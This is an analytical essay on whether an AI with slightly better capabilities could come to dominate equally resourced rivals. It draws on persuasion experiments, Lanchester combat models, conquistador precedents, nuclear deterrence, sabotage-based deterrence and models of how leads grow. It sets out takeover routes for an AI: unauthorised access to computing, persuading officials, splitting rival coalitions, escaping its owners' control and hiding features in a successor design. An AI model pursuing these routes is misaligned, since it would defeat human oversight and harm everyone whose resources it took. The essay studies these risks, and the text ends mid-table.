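This helps explain how an AI with a small share of the world's resources might eventually acquire a large one. But seven years is a very long time in a takeoff. Equal rivals could build their own automated factories in that time, and they could all grow at Binder's rate because the technology would be available to all of them. A would gain on B by starting earlier or managing its factories better. Binder calculates that if output doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production.

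### Chips and building sites

Construction slows this down. In the first part of his series, Binder notes that Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one or two years. Standard machinery arrives within weeks, while specialised equipment can take more than a year. He thinks robots working day and night could finish most factories in three to six months. He halves the delay in his calculations because a builder pays for materials gradually. Even with these delays, he expects a fully automated economy to double in well under two years.

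One reader objected that the most advanced chips could delay everything else, because they are very complex to make and money alone might not expand production quickly. Binder answered that chips would be a small fraction of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that building more plants at once could compensate for long delays. He admitted that he hadn't investigated the question in detail.

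The objection is more serious for A than for the economy as a whole. A small industry can grow quickly without using many of the world's resources, but only if its suppliers can grow too. An economy could continue for a time with older chips, but A needs advanced ones to run more copies of itself. If A and B both have money and the chip plants are already full, A might use its better forecasts to order first, but it can't get the plants to produce extra chips that year.

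Binder's estimates also assume that AI can do all the work. He says current systems are not close to that, and that his own attempts to automate his job have failed. A contributor to Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* imagines all humans dying of a plague, and asks whether AI could keep its power stations running, repair its equipment, mine quartz and turn it into new chips. The contributor expects it to be fairly late before AI can do all this without humans.

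But AI doesn't have to be fully self-sufficient for production to grow rapidly. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to that one, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This works only if people can switch jobs easily, and a former accountant may not be able to do the specialised work that robots can't.

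The pace of a takeoff determines whether this construction matters in the contest between A and B. If ten years of AI progress took four months, even a factory built as quickly as Tesla's wouldn't be finished in that time. A would have to rely on existing equipment, most of which belongs to other people.

### Earning and borrowing

Buying a factory can be much quicker than building one. Binder finds that taking apart existing buildings and machines for reuse would bring the whole economy's growth forward by a few months at most, because most of them either serve people's daily needs or are the wrong kind. But a single competitor can double its equipment by buying somebody else's.

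Earning the money first could take years. In the earlier example, A chose better projects and earned 20% a year, while B earned 10%. If each started with $100 million, A would need almost four years to double its capital.

Borrowing can greatly shorten this time. Suppose A and B each borrow $400 million at 8% interest and invest it along with $100 million of their own. A earns $100 million and pays $32 million in interest, so its own capital grows by 68% in a year. B earns $50 million and pays the same interest, so its capital grows by 18%. Borrowing has raised the gap between their growth rates from 10 percentage points to 50.

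Borrowing also makes a mistake much more expensive. If A's projects lost 20% in one year, the loss would be $100 million, and A would have nothing left to pay the interest. Lenders would therefore want evidence that A's forecasts were good, such as several years of results. In a fast takeoff, A might not have time to build that record. Wealthy lenders might also prefer to buy A outright.

Everyone else would be trying to buy the same things. Binder expects investors to bid up the prices of machinery and construction at the start of an industrial boom, so physical goods would become more expensive before getting cheaper. A would get the most for its money by predicting the boom and buying before prices rose.

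An AI might also take resources without paying for them. In 2026, AI agents repeatedly accessed external computer systems without authorisation. Luuk accepts that purely digital methods like this are the main exception to his argument, because an agent can test many approaches at computer speed. An AI can use stolen computing power immediately, but the owner can switch it off.

### Persuading people to help

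If A can't buy or borrow something, it could try to persuade the owner to hand it over. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI's persuasiveness with that of skilled humans, with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. The researchers were from Oxford University, the UK's AI Security Institute and other institutions.

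In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Discussing the proposal with an AI shifted opinions by about 13 points more than chatting to an AI about something non-political.

| Human persuaders | Average shift | AI's lead over them |
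|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

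In the fourth experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with an unrelated conversation, while canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased it by 6.6 pence. The amounts were tiny, and the donors had only just received the money. At the same rate, a million conversations would bring in about £213,000 extra, far too little to pay for a data centre.

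The effects also faded. Among people the researchers contacted again, typically ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. A could more easily persuade people to make a quick decision, such as signing a contract, than to support it for years.

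This is good evidence that AI can out-argue people by text, but much weaker evidence about whether A could out-argue B. The AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

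With the same chips, B could produce as many words as A. A's better predictions might help it choose the right argument for each person, but the study didn't test that. Reaching people may matter more than persuading each of them. Hackenburg and colleagues note that exposure to messages varies far more than their persuasiveness, so B could have the advantage if more people used its chatbot.

People who control valuable resources often can't hand them over alone. Luuk recommends requiring several people to approve important actions, with checks that don't depend on a single conversation. In the study, 48% of people who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to an AI. If A persuaded each of three officials at the same rate, and they decided independently, all three would agree about 11% of the time.

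## Can the more capable side defeat a larger or united opponent?

A could try to seize by force whatever it can't buy, borrow or persuade people to hand over. Its rivals could then combine against it, so being slightly better than each of them might not be enough. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out two simple laws for how much better a smaller force must be to match a larger one.

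### Lanchester's laws

MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, begins with a battle in which everyone can see the enemy and aim at individual targets. Each side then loses units at a rate that depends on how many enemies are shooting at it:

rate of A's losses = e_B × N_B

rate of B's losses = e_A × N_A

Here N is the number of units a side has left, and e is its effectiveness, the number of enemy units that each of its units destroys per day. The quantity e_A × N_A² − e_B × N_B² therefore stays constant throughout the battle, so the side that starts with the larger e × N² wins, a result known as the square law. Numbers matter so much because a bigger force both fires more shots and gives the enemy more targets to destroy. A force half the size of its opponent needs four times the effectiveness to fight to a draw.

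The linear law applies when units fire into an area without seeing their targets, as artillery often does. A shell is more likely to hit something when the area is crowded, so each side's losses are proportional to the product of the two sides' numbers. The side with the larger e × N wins, and a force half the size needs only twice the effectiveness to match its opponent. Lanchester thought hand-to-hand fighting also followed a linear law.

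Both laws assume that the two sides fight without reinforcements, at constant effectiveness, until one of them has nothing left.

### One AI against four

Suppose A has four rivals, and all five have the same resources and the same number of military drones. The table shows how effective A's drones would have to be, as a multiple of its rivals', for A to fight to a draw.

| A's opponents | Square law | Linear law |
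|---|---|---|
| One rival | 1 | 1 |
| Two rivals, united | 4 | 2 |
| Four rivals, united | 16 | 4 |
| Four rivals, one at a time | 4 | 4 |

Under the square law, A gains a great deal by keeping its rivals apart. If its drones were five times as effective as theirs, it could defeat all four rivals one after another and keep about 45% of its force. If the four united, they would destroy A and keep about 83% of their combined force. Even after A had beaten two of them, the other two could still win together, provided A hadn't replaced its losses or captured any drones.

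A sixteenfold advantage is less extreme than it sounds, because A would have it if each of its drones were four times as deadly as a rival's and four times as hard to destroy. A could also match all four rivals by building four times as many ordinary drones from the same materials. Under the square law, a given improvement is therefore worth more if it lets A build more drones from the same materials than if it makes each one deadlier.

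Finding allies could help even more. MacKay shows that a mixed force fights as if every unit had the average effectiveness. If one rival joined A against the other three, A's drones would need to be only 3.5 times as effective as everyone else's. If two joined, A's side would outnumber its opponents, and A's drones wouldn't need to be any more effective than theirs.

Better prediction could also change which law applies. If A knew where its rivals' drones were and could hide its own, it could aim while they fired blindly. Unaimed fire becomes less effective as its targets spread out, so hiding the same drones in ten times the area would cut A's rate of losses to a tenth. MacKay adds that a small but far superior force may benefit from something like the linear law even when both sides aim, because it has plenty of targets while the larger force can't take full advantage of its numbers.

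### What real battles show

Neither law fits historical battles well. *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (Fain, 1977) examined 60 engagements in Italy in 1943 and 1944, most of which lasted two or three days. The ratio of the two sides' numbers predicted the winner poorly, as it did in an earlier study of battles from 1618 to 1905. Fain also estimated an exponent that should be 0 under the square law and 1 under the linear law. Her estimate was −0.59, which would mean that troops became deadlier as they suffered casualties. When she replaced raw numbers with scores that allowed for weapons, terrain and, where records existed, training, morale and leadership, the exponent rose to a more plausible 0.47.

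*Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) used better data, detailed daily records of two of the Second World War's largest battles, but found that none of the basic laws fitted particularly well and none consistently did better than the others. *Lanchester models and the battle of Britain* (Johnson and MacKay, 2011) found that both sides' losses depended mainly on how many aircraft the Germans sent. Its best fit implies that when the Germans doubled their flights, British losses rose about 2.3-fold and German losses about 1.9-fold. Under the square law, German losses should have depended only on British numbers.

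MacKay also reports Dean Hartley's analysis of a range of battles, which implies that fighting strength grows with numbers to the power of 0.7, not 2. A would then need only about 2.6 times its rivals' effectiveness to match all four together. But researchers have found very different exponents for different battles, so 2.6 is no more dependable than the square law's 16. The evidence against the square law favours A because it means that a larger force can't rely on its size, but it is much weaker evidence that an AI could be skilful enough to beat four competent opponents.

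### The conquistadors

Daniel Kokotajlo thinks people overestimate how strong a conqueror has to be. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he criticises as simplistic a model of military takeovers in which an AI could take over the world only if it was more powerful than everyone else combined.

Kokotajlo's counterexamples come from the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec Empire and Francisco Pizarro the Inca Empire, while Afonso de Albuquerque captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. According to *Cortes Pizarro and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Afonso usually had about a thousand European soldiers and fought larger forces, and he had largely completed his plan by 1513. Kokotajlo attributes these conquests to a moderate technological advantage combined with better strategy and diplomacy. He suspects the conquistadors were better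 strategists because they had more experience. Pizarro could learn from Cortés's conquest, whereas the Incas had never faced such an invasion.

One objection is that about 98% of Cortés's army were local allies, so one coalition beat another. Kokotajlo regards this as part of his case, because Cortés recruited those allies through diplomacy and later used local troops to attack neighbouring empires. In Lanchester's terms, he changed the numbers on each side instead of overcoming a numerical disadvantage. An AI that could recruit allies this way might need only a small force of its own.

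Critics also argue that smallpox and other European diseases had already shattered American societies. Kokotajlo replies that disease didn't help Afonso in Asia, and that a region 10,000 times the size of an invading force would still be 1,000 times as large after losing 90% of its strength. His critics answer that a society that loses 90% of its people may no longer have a chain of command, so its power could fall by far more than 90%. Kokotajlo accepted for a while that such conquests might require a time of chaos, but he changed his mind after reading three histories of the period.

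The importance of weapons is harder to settle. The Spaniards had steel, guns and horses, and one military historian describes Native American military technology as thousands of years behind. In *predictions questions about conquistadors*, Kokotajlo guessed that armour and horses had mattered more than guns, though he gave his exact ranking only a 20% chance of being right. He doubts that equipment alone explains the result. His plausible but untestable view is that 500 local warriors would not have conquered Mexico if Cortés had trained them, given them all his weapons and left.

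These cases show that a small force can sometimes conquer a much larger society, but the Aztecs were far less prepared for Cortés than B would be for A. B would have equal resources, similar technology and a good idea of what an advanced AI can do. Japan in the 1850s also faced powers with much better weapons, but it had seen what they did elsewhere, and it kept its independence and adopted their technology. A gradual takeoff would give B time to respond as Japan did, but after a sudden one B might understand A as poorly as the Aztecs understood Cortés.

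### Attacking a prepared defence

The political scientist Alex Weisiger doubts that even a very intelligent AI would easily defeat a competent modern army. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), written for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, he explains that modern weapons can destroy any force that gathers in one place, so armies spread out, hide, and give up ground to gain time. An AI might find the most efficient way through such defences, but that route would "still be far from free".

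Stephen Biddle, another political scientist, argued similarly in the 2004 book *Military Power* that victory depends heavily on how armies use their forces, and that neither numbers nor technology is a reliable guide by itself. Armies can survive enormous firepower if they use cover, spread out and coordinate different kinds of weapons, and can lose very quickly if they don't. This supports A's hopes of beating an unskilled opponent, but is much less encouraging if B's owners already know how to defend themselves and need only hold their ground.

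Superior planning also can't remove all the risk. Weisiger's example is Germany's conquest of France in 1940, which depended on misleading the Allies about where the main attack would come. If French and British generals had understood the plan sooner, they could have cut off and surrounded the attacking army. An AI might identify the best available gamble, but that gamble could still fail. A defender can also vary its choices to become harder to predict, as in matching pennies.

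An AI's speed might help it more than its cunning, for example by letting it direct swarms of drones faster than people could respond. Weisiger replies that opponents develop countermeasures, as Russia and Ukraine have done with jamming and nets. He expects both sides to destroy each other's equipment so quickly that resupply would limit even an AI-run army. If A and B had equal factories, A would need to lose less equipment than B or get more out of the same materials to gain an advantage.

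Weisiger thinks hacking is where an AI could most plausibly far outperform people. But he points out that defenders can disconnect their most important systems from outside networks, and that Russia hasn't disabled Ukrainian society through hacking despite having strong reasons to try.

All this is a strong argument against easy victories with improved versions of today's weapons. The argument is weaker for a weapon that nobody has prepared for, and Weisiger acknowledges that we can't predict what an advanced AI might invent. Even with such a weapon, a side that won its battles might be unable to rule its opponents. The United States had far more military power than its opponents in Afghanistan and Iraq but couldn't impose the governments it wanted.

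An army may also struggle to use what an AI gives it. Former US navy secretary Richard Danzig told Pruet, Makanju and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb it (*AI and International Security*, OpenAI, 2026). An AI that commanded its own drones could avoid some of this difficulty, but only if somebody had put it in command or it had taken control.

### Nuclear weapons

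To dominate the world, A would have to overcome countries that can respond with nuclear weapons. A defender doesn't need to win a nuclear war to deter an attack, because the damage from even one successful strike might outweigh what the attacker hoped to gain.

Suppose a country has 200 nuclear warheads, and A can destroy or intercept each one with 99% reliability. On average, two would get through, and the chance of stopping all 200 would be about 13%. To have a 90% chance of stopping them all, A would need to be about 99.95% reliable. These figures assume failures are independent. A breakthrough that revealed every hidden submarine at once would greatly improve A's chances, while a single flaw in its defences could let many warheads through together.

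Submarines are especially important because they are hard to find. As an illustration rather than a forecast, Pruet and colleagues suppose that AI makes progress in underwater detection ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made as much progress as it would have in a century at the old rate. The last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines wouldn't yet have begun its first deployment, but detection technology would be fifty years beyond what people had expected by the end of the submarine's service life.

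Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is more confident, according to Amadori and colleagues. He expects superintelligence to give a decisive military advantage even against nuclear deterrents, partly because robot factories might produce thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. But A would have to build those factories before its opponents responded, and equal rivals could use their own factories to build more missiles.

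*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) identifies two conditions a superintelligence would have to meet to give its first developer a decisive military advantage. It would have to produce an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability, since other states could otherwise keep up or intervene, and it would have to undermine existing deterrents, especially nuclear ones. A could meet the first condition and fail the second. For example, it might design much better drones within a week but still have no way to find a nuclear-armed submarine.

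However, nuclear weapons don't deter everything. A country might threaten nuclear war to prevent an invasion, but it probably wouldn't do so to stop A from winning contracts or buying up its competitors. Weisiger notes that most countries have no nuclear weapons, and that nuclear powers have often struggled against opponents without them. A could therefore become far more powerful than B without testing anyone's nuclear deterrent, though that would fall short of world domination.

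### Why a slight lead may not be enough

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that if AI advances through numbered levels, no single level need give the side that reaches it a decisive advantage over a rival one level behind. An AI at level 30 might be able to dominate rivals at level 15 but not those at level 29.

The length of a lead depends on the pace of the takeoff. A 15-level gap is a 15-month lead if a new level arrives every month, but only about a two-week lead if one arrives every day.

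Rivals can also close the gap by stealing the leading model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are generally at level two or three on a five-level security scale, and only the highest level is meant to withstand the most capable states. Theft would be especially useful under resource parity, because B would already have enough chips to run the stolen copy on the same scale as A.

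Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a rapid intelligence explosion makes people more likely to lose control of the leading AI, in which case no country would gain the advantage. This is a good reason for governments not to race, but it doesn't rule out domination by A, because A could escape its owners' control and gain the advantage itself.

### Would rivals act in time?

Sabotage is easier than winning a battle because one successful rival may be enough. Under the square law, four rivals benefit greatly from fighting together, but any one of them might be able to disable A's data centre without help. If each had an independent 50% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 94%. But each might leave the risk to the others. If that reduced each rival's chance to 10%, the combined chance would fall to about 34%.

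In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang base a system of deterrence on this possibility. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear strategy. If one country tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would disrupt the project. They might start with covert sabotage, then move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centres. The threat of this response would deter countries from trying.

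Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think a version of this system already exists, because the largest training runs need huge, visible data centres. They want to make it more stable by building data centres away from cities, agreeing which projects are acceptable and using AI to help with inspections. They also propose controlling who can obtain advanced chips and models, and investing in domestic chip manufacturing.

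The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, considers the plan worth having in reserve but doubts that it describes the current situation. It works only if everyone believes that superintelligence is near, that rivals will intervene, and that their intervention will either succeed or lead to total war. Countries have rarely acted on much clearer threats. North Korea, for example, correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to stop it from building nuclear weapons. Mowshowitz also expects sabotage to become harder as AIs do more of the work and check it for errors, and he isn't sure what a delay of a few months would achieve.

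Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that developers will keep finding more efficient algorithms, and eventually may not need giant data centres to go beyond today's best systems. Deterrence might therefore only slow progress for a time. If cyberattacks stopped working but missiles still worked, rivals would have only their most dangerous option left. A country might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed a decisive training run was under way.

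These problems are worse if A and B have equal hardware. An inspector could count A's chips and find only as many as B has. The danger would come from A's software and what it had learned to predict, neither of which is visible from a satellite. B might not realise how far behind it was until A began to use its advantage. A's better forecasts might also let it see an attack coming and move its work elsewhere, or sabotage B first.

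Katzke and Futerman still expect a race to carry a serious risk of war. They think a country can avoid that risk only if its rivals don't understand what is at stake, don't know about the project, or think they can win. They consider secrecy unlikely given the size of the project. However, this reasoning assumes that superintelligence would be decisive and that governments know it. In practice, governments are likely to be uncertain and might wait too long.

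A gradual takeoff gives rivals time to form an alliance, but no single advance may look alarming enough to justify an attack. A fast takeoff would provide a much clearer warning, but perhaps only days before it was too late to respond.

### Reasons to make a deal

Fighting destroys things that both sides want. Suppose A and B are competing for resources worth $100 billion, and A has a 70% chance of winning a fight that would cost each side $10 billion. On average, fighting would leave A with $60 billion and B with $20 billion. Any peaceful division that gave A between $60 billion and $80 billion, and B the rest, would be better for both than fighting.

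A deal can fail because the two sides disagree about who would win. A could try to prove its superiority by publishing forecasts, but demonstrating its best methods might help B copy or counter them. B might also think A is bluffing.

An even harder problem is that A may not be able to credibly promise to behave well once it is stronger. If B accepts $30 billion today and A's capability doubles next month, A could demand the rest. B might prefer to fight now, while it still has a 30% chance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think preventive war is particularly plausible when a country can't credibly promise not to use advanced AI to dominate others. A faster takeoff would mean A could profit from breaking its promise sooner.

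Aschenbrenner hopes that a clear lead would make an agreement easier. Amadori and colleagues quote his proposal that the United States should wait until it is obviously going to win and then offer China a deal. China would get a share of superintelligence's peaceful benefits and a guarantee that the United States wouldn't interfere in its affairs. In return, it would accept limits on the spread of the technology. A weaker rival might well accept the deal if it had no better option. But it could do little to enforce the guarantee, so it might prefer to attack before the lead became decisive.

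Agreements are easier to enforce if they are made earlier, while competitors are still roughly equal. Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each country would prefer that nobody raced and will race only if it expects others to. If so, inspections could be enough to prevent a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate a similar argument with rough scores. At one stage they give each side 3 points if neither races and 1 if both do, while a country that races alone gets 3 and the other gets 0. With these scores, racing never does worse than holding back, so even a slight suspicion that the other side will race would favour racing. Their case for restraint therefore depends on their claims that racing provokes others to race and that cooperation brings additional benefits.

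Unlike countries, A and B might be able to merge by jointly building a successor that pursued a compromise between their goals, then handing over their resources to it. If both could inspect its code, neither would have to trust the other's future promises. This is speculative, and A's superior ability would be a problem too, because A might hide something in the design that B couldn't find. B could reduce that risk by insisting on a simple design or by handing over its resources in stages. A successful merger could produce a single dominant AI without a war, but B's goals would still shape what that AI did.

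## Does a small lead grow or shrink?

How long B can afford to wait before fighting or making a deal depends on whether A's lead is growing. If capability grows at a steady rate, a lead in time translates into a ratio of capabilities:

A's capability / B's capability = 2^(L/D)

Here L is how far B is behind in time, and D is how long capability takes to double.

| Capability doubles every | One-week lead | One-month lead | Four-month lead |
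|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 1.01 | 1.06 | 1.26 |
| Four months | 1.04 | 1.19 | 2 |
| Two weeks | 1.4 | 4.5 | about 400 |

A fast takeoff could therefore turn a four-month lead into an enormous gap in capability if B stayed four months behind. But B's delay might also shrink. If capability doubled ten times as quickly and the delay fell to a tenth, the ratio of A's capability to B's wouldn't change. That ratio grows only if the delay shrinks by a smaller proportion than the doubling time.

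### Kokotajlo's thirty-year lead

Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) starts from Christiano's description of the future as being like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo claimed that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the entire world of thirty years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 Elo points stronger than the entire world of 1910, which implies roughly a 90% chance of winning.

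If progress became 10 times as fast, a 3-year lead would be worth as much as a 30-year lead at the earlier pace, and if it became 100 times as fast, a 0.3-year lead would be. Kokotajlo thought one AI project might get that far ahead, and put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more, even in a gradual takeoff.

The historical comparison is shaky because an army depends on the economy behind it. German tanks from 1939 might soon have run out of fuel and spare parts in 1910. But Kokotajlo also answered a common objection, that one project would have to invent faster than the rest of the world combined. In his model, every project can use all the published ideas plus its own secret ones. The project with the most secrets therefore has the most ideas to build on, even if everyone else combined finds far more.

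He didn't expect secrets to leak 10 to 100 times as quickly, since the people and institutions leaking them would be much the same as today's. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still needed four more years to build its first atomic bomb. He also didn't think a project would have to sell its ideas to survive. DeepMind was then losing about a billion dollars a year, and its parent company kept funding it. He thought a coalition of rivals would find sharing research harder than organising a trade embargo, because AI progress depends on a few talented people talking face to face.

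### Why he withdrew the argument

Kokotajlo later recommended leaving the essay out of a collection of the best posts of 2019. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he explained that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time.

Suppose B gains ten useful ideas a month, from its own research and other people's, and A has 360 secret ideas, so B is three years behind. If research speeds up and B gains 100 ideas a month, the same 360 ideas put it only 3.6 months behind. To stay three years ahead, A would need 3,600 secret ideas. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* calls this almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year lead during the twentieth century.

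Kokotajlo compares two projects, each keeping all its ideas secret, to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the leading project's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance still grows slightly, but the time gap shrinks dramatically.

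His revised view was that a decisive advantage becomes less likely the more widely AI progress is spread. He still thought one company could probably gain one if it did 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He also thought a decisive advantage was probably more likely than in past technological revolutions, because leaks and spying wouldn't speed up as much as AI progress.

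A's lead over B can shrink in time even as the ratio of their capabilities grows. If each secret idea makes a system 0.1% better, 360 of them make A about 1.4 times as capable as B. If A doubles its secrets to 720 while research speeds up tenfold, it becomes about twice as capable as B, though its lead falls from three years to about seven months. A reader suggested that a decisive advantage might depend on the lead in ideas, and Kokotajlo agreed that a model built on that would probably be better than his. The lead in time still matters, because seven months would be enough for many software experiments but too short to build most factories.

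The comparison with identical cars also leaves out A's main advantage, its better research. If A is 20% faster at every stage and neither AI learns from the other, B will take 12 months to reach the level A reached in 10, and 24 months to reach the level A reached in 20. A's lead in time therefore keeps growing, even if they start level. Shared research would shrink that lead, so the outcome depends on how much of A's progress B can copy.

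### How rivals catch up

The easiest way for B to catch up is to read what A publishes, and even a product announcement can help. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI published a graph showing how performance improved when the model used more compute to answer, and Davidson thinks the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. He adds that the Chinese company DeepSeek developed its R1 model by copying and improving on American companies' training techniques.

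Employees who change jobs can take unpublished methods with them. They also know which ideas failed, so their new employer doesn't have to test them. Kokotajlo recalls that early in the Industrial Revolution, Britain passed laws to keep its new technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. A could prevent much of this leakage if AIs did its research, because few people would know its methods.

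B can close the gap at once by stealing a copy of A, but the copy is only as capable as A was on the day of the theft. If B took a month to get the copy running and A's capability doubled every two weeks, A would by then be 4.5 times as capable as the copy.

B can also learn from A's product without stealing anything. If A sells access to its model, B can send that model many problems and train its own on the answers, a method called distillation. B then gains some of A's skills without repeating the research behind them. A could refuse to sell access, or sell only an older model, but it would then earn less money to spend on new chips.

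It is hard to predict whether copying will speed up along with invention. Suppose B always needs three months to copy A's latest work. A will be about 19% more capable than B if capability doubles every year, and about 90 times as capable if it doubles every two weeks. In a gradual takeoff, B would have an AI nearly as good as A's to help it copy. Copying might then speed up at least as much as invention, since B would start with clues about what works that A didn't have. After an abrupt jump, B would have to copy A's work with a much worse AI.

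### How large are leads today?

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give a rough idea of how quickly developers catch up. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that tripling software efficiency adds about 7 points, so the gap is equivalent to roughly a 3.5-fold improvement in software. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the lag at three months and about 7 points.

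The lag between open-weight and closed models varies with the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test that uses photographs of partly built IKEA furniture. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different combination of tests and found a shorter lag on 17 June. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 points, matching the first closed model to reach that score, which was released 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had already reached 60, and the 3.4-month lag doesn't show how long open models will take to reach that score.

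All these lags rely on release dates, so they leave out better models that companies may be using privately. They could also understate the gap if developers train their models for well-known tests. And they compare developers with unequal resources, so they can't show how long A would stay ahead of an equally equipped B.

Real developers are far from resource parity. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together were probably using less than half.

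Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google alone held around a quarter of all AI compute sold since 2022. About three quarters of that came from chips Google had designed itself.

These five companies are all American. Everyone else, including every Chinese company, owned at most about 29% of AI compute, so on these figures American companies owned at least 2.4 times as much as Chinese ones. The true ratio is uncertain because the data don't cover every chip.

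Companies also rent chips to one another, so ownership is a poor guide to who uses them. Epoch AI notes that Google divides its compute among its AI lab, its other products and its cloud customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore announces separate estimates of how much compute five leading developers use.

If more than half of the world's AI compute is outside the leading laboratories, resource parity could end quickly. Suppose A and B each use 12% of the total, and A becomes so productive that it can outbid other customers for another 24%. A would then have three times as much compute as B without building any chips.

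### When gaps feed one another

Sytsma's model describes how leads in technology, deployment and hardware can strengthen one another. Let Δx be the gap in technology, Δz the gap in how widely each side deploys AI, Δh the gap in hardware, and Δy the gap in income. All four are differences between logarithms. Once any temporary head start is over, the first three change at these rates:

rate of change of Δx = λ_x × Δx + β × min(Δz, Δh)

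rate of change of Δz = λ_z × Δz + ρ × Δx − τ × max(Δz − Δh, 0)

rate of change of Δh = λ_h × Δh + μ × Δy

During the head start, each equation also has a constant for the leader's temporary advantage.

Each λ is a self-term, which sets whether a gap would shrink or grow if nothing else affected it. A gap with a λ of −0.14 halves about every five years, and one with a positive λ grows. The other terms connect the gaps. Wider use of AI gives developers experience that improves the technology (β), better technology encourages wider use (ρ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ). The leader deploys AI more slowly if it lacks the hardware to run as much as it wants (τ).

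When hardware is plentiful, the gaps in technology and deployment shrink if λ_x and λ_z are both negative and

λ_x × λ_z > β × ρ

Suppose both self-terms are −0.2, so that each gap would shrink on its own. Their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is less than 0.04, so the gaps still shrink. A leader that starts 10% ahead in both technology and deployment is about 1% ahead in each after 20 years. If β and ρ are both 0.3, their product is 0.09, which is more than 0.04, so both gaps grow, and after 20 years the same leader has about twice the follower's level in each.

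Scarce hardware slows deployment at first, but it can end up protecting the leader. Higher income buys more hardware, which allows more deployment, which improves the technology and raises income again. If capital moves quickly to wherever it is most productive, this loop makes the gaps grow when

β × μ > λ_x × (λ_h + μ)

Suppose λ_x and λ_h are both −0.2 and β is 0.5. If μ is 0.05, the left side is 0.025 and the right side is 0.03, so the gaps shrink. If the leader puts twice as much of its extra income into hardware, μ is 0.1, the left side rises to 0.05, the right side falls to 0.02, and the gaps grow. Sytsma treats 0.1 as a wartime level of investment, about 10% of national output a year.

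Resource parity makes this loop slow to start. If hardware limits deployment and A and B have the same amount, A can't deploy more AI than B, however good its technology is. Suppose A's technology is 20% better, μ is 0.05 and the self-term is −0.2. After a year, A will have a little under 1% more hardware than B, but its technological lead will have shrunk to about 16%.

### How often one side becomes a hundred times richer

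Nobody knows the right values for most of these terms, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. The leader began with an advantage lasting 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and each simulation ran to the end of year 20. In about a fifth of the simulations, the dynamics favoured convergence. In about half, the leader's income became at least a hundred times the follower's, which would require its economy to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster.

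| Cause of the hundredfold gap | Simulations | Share of hundredfold gaps |
|---|---|---|
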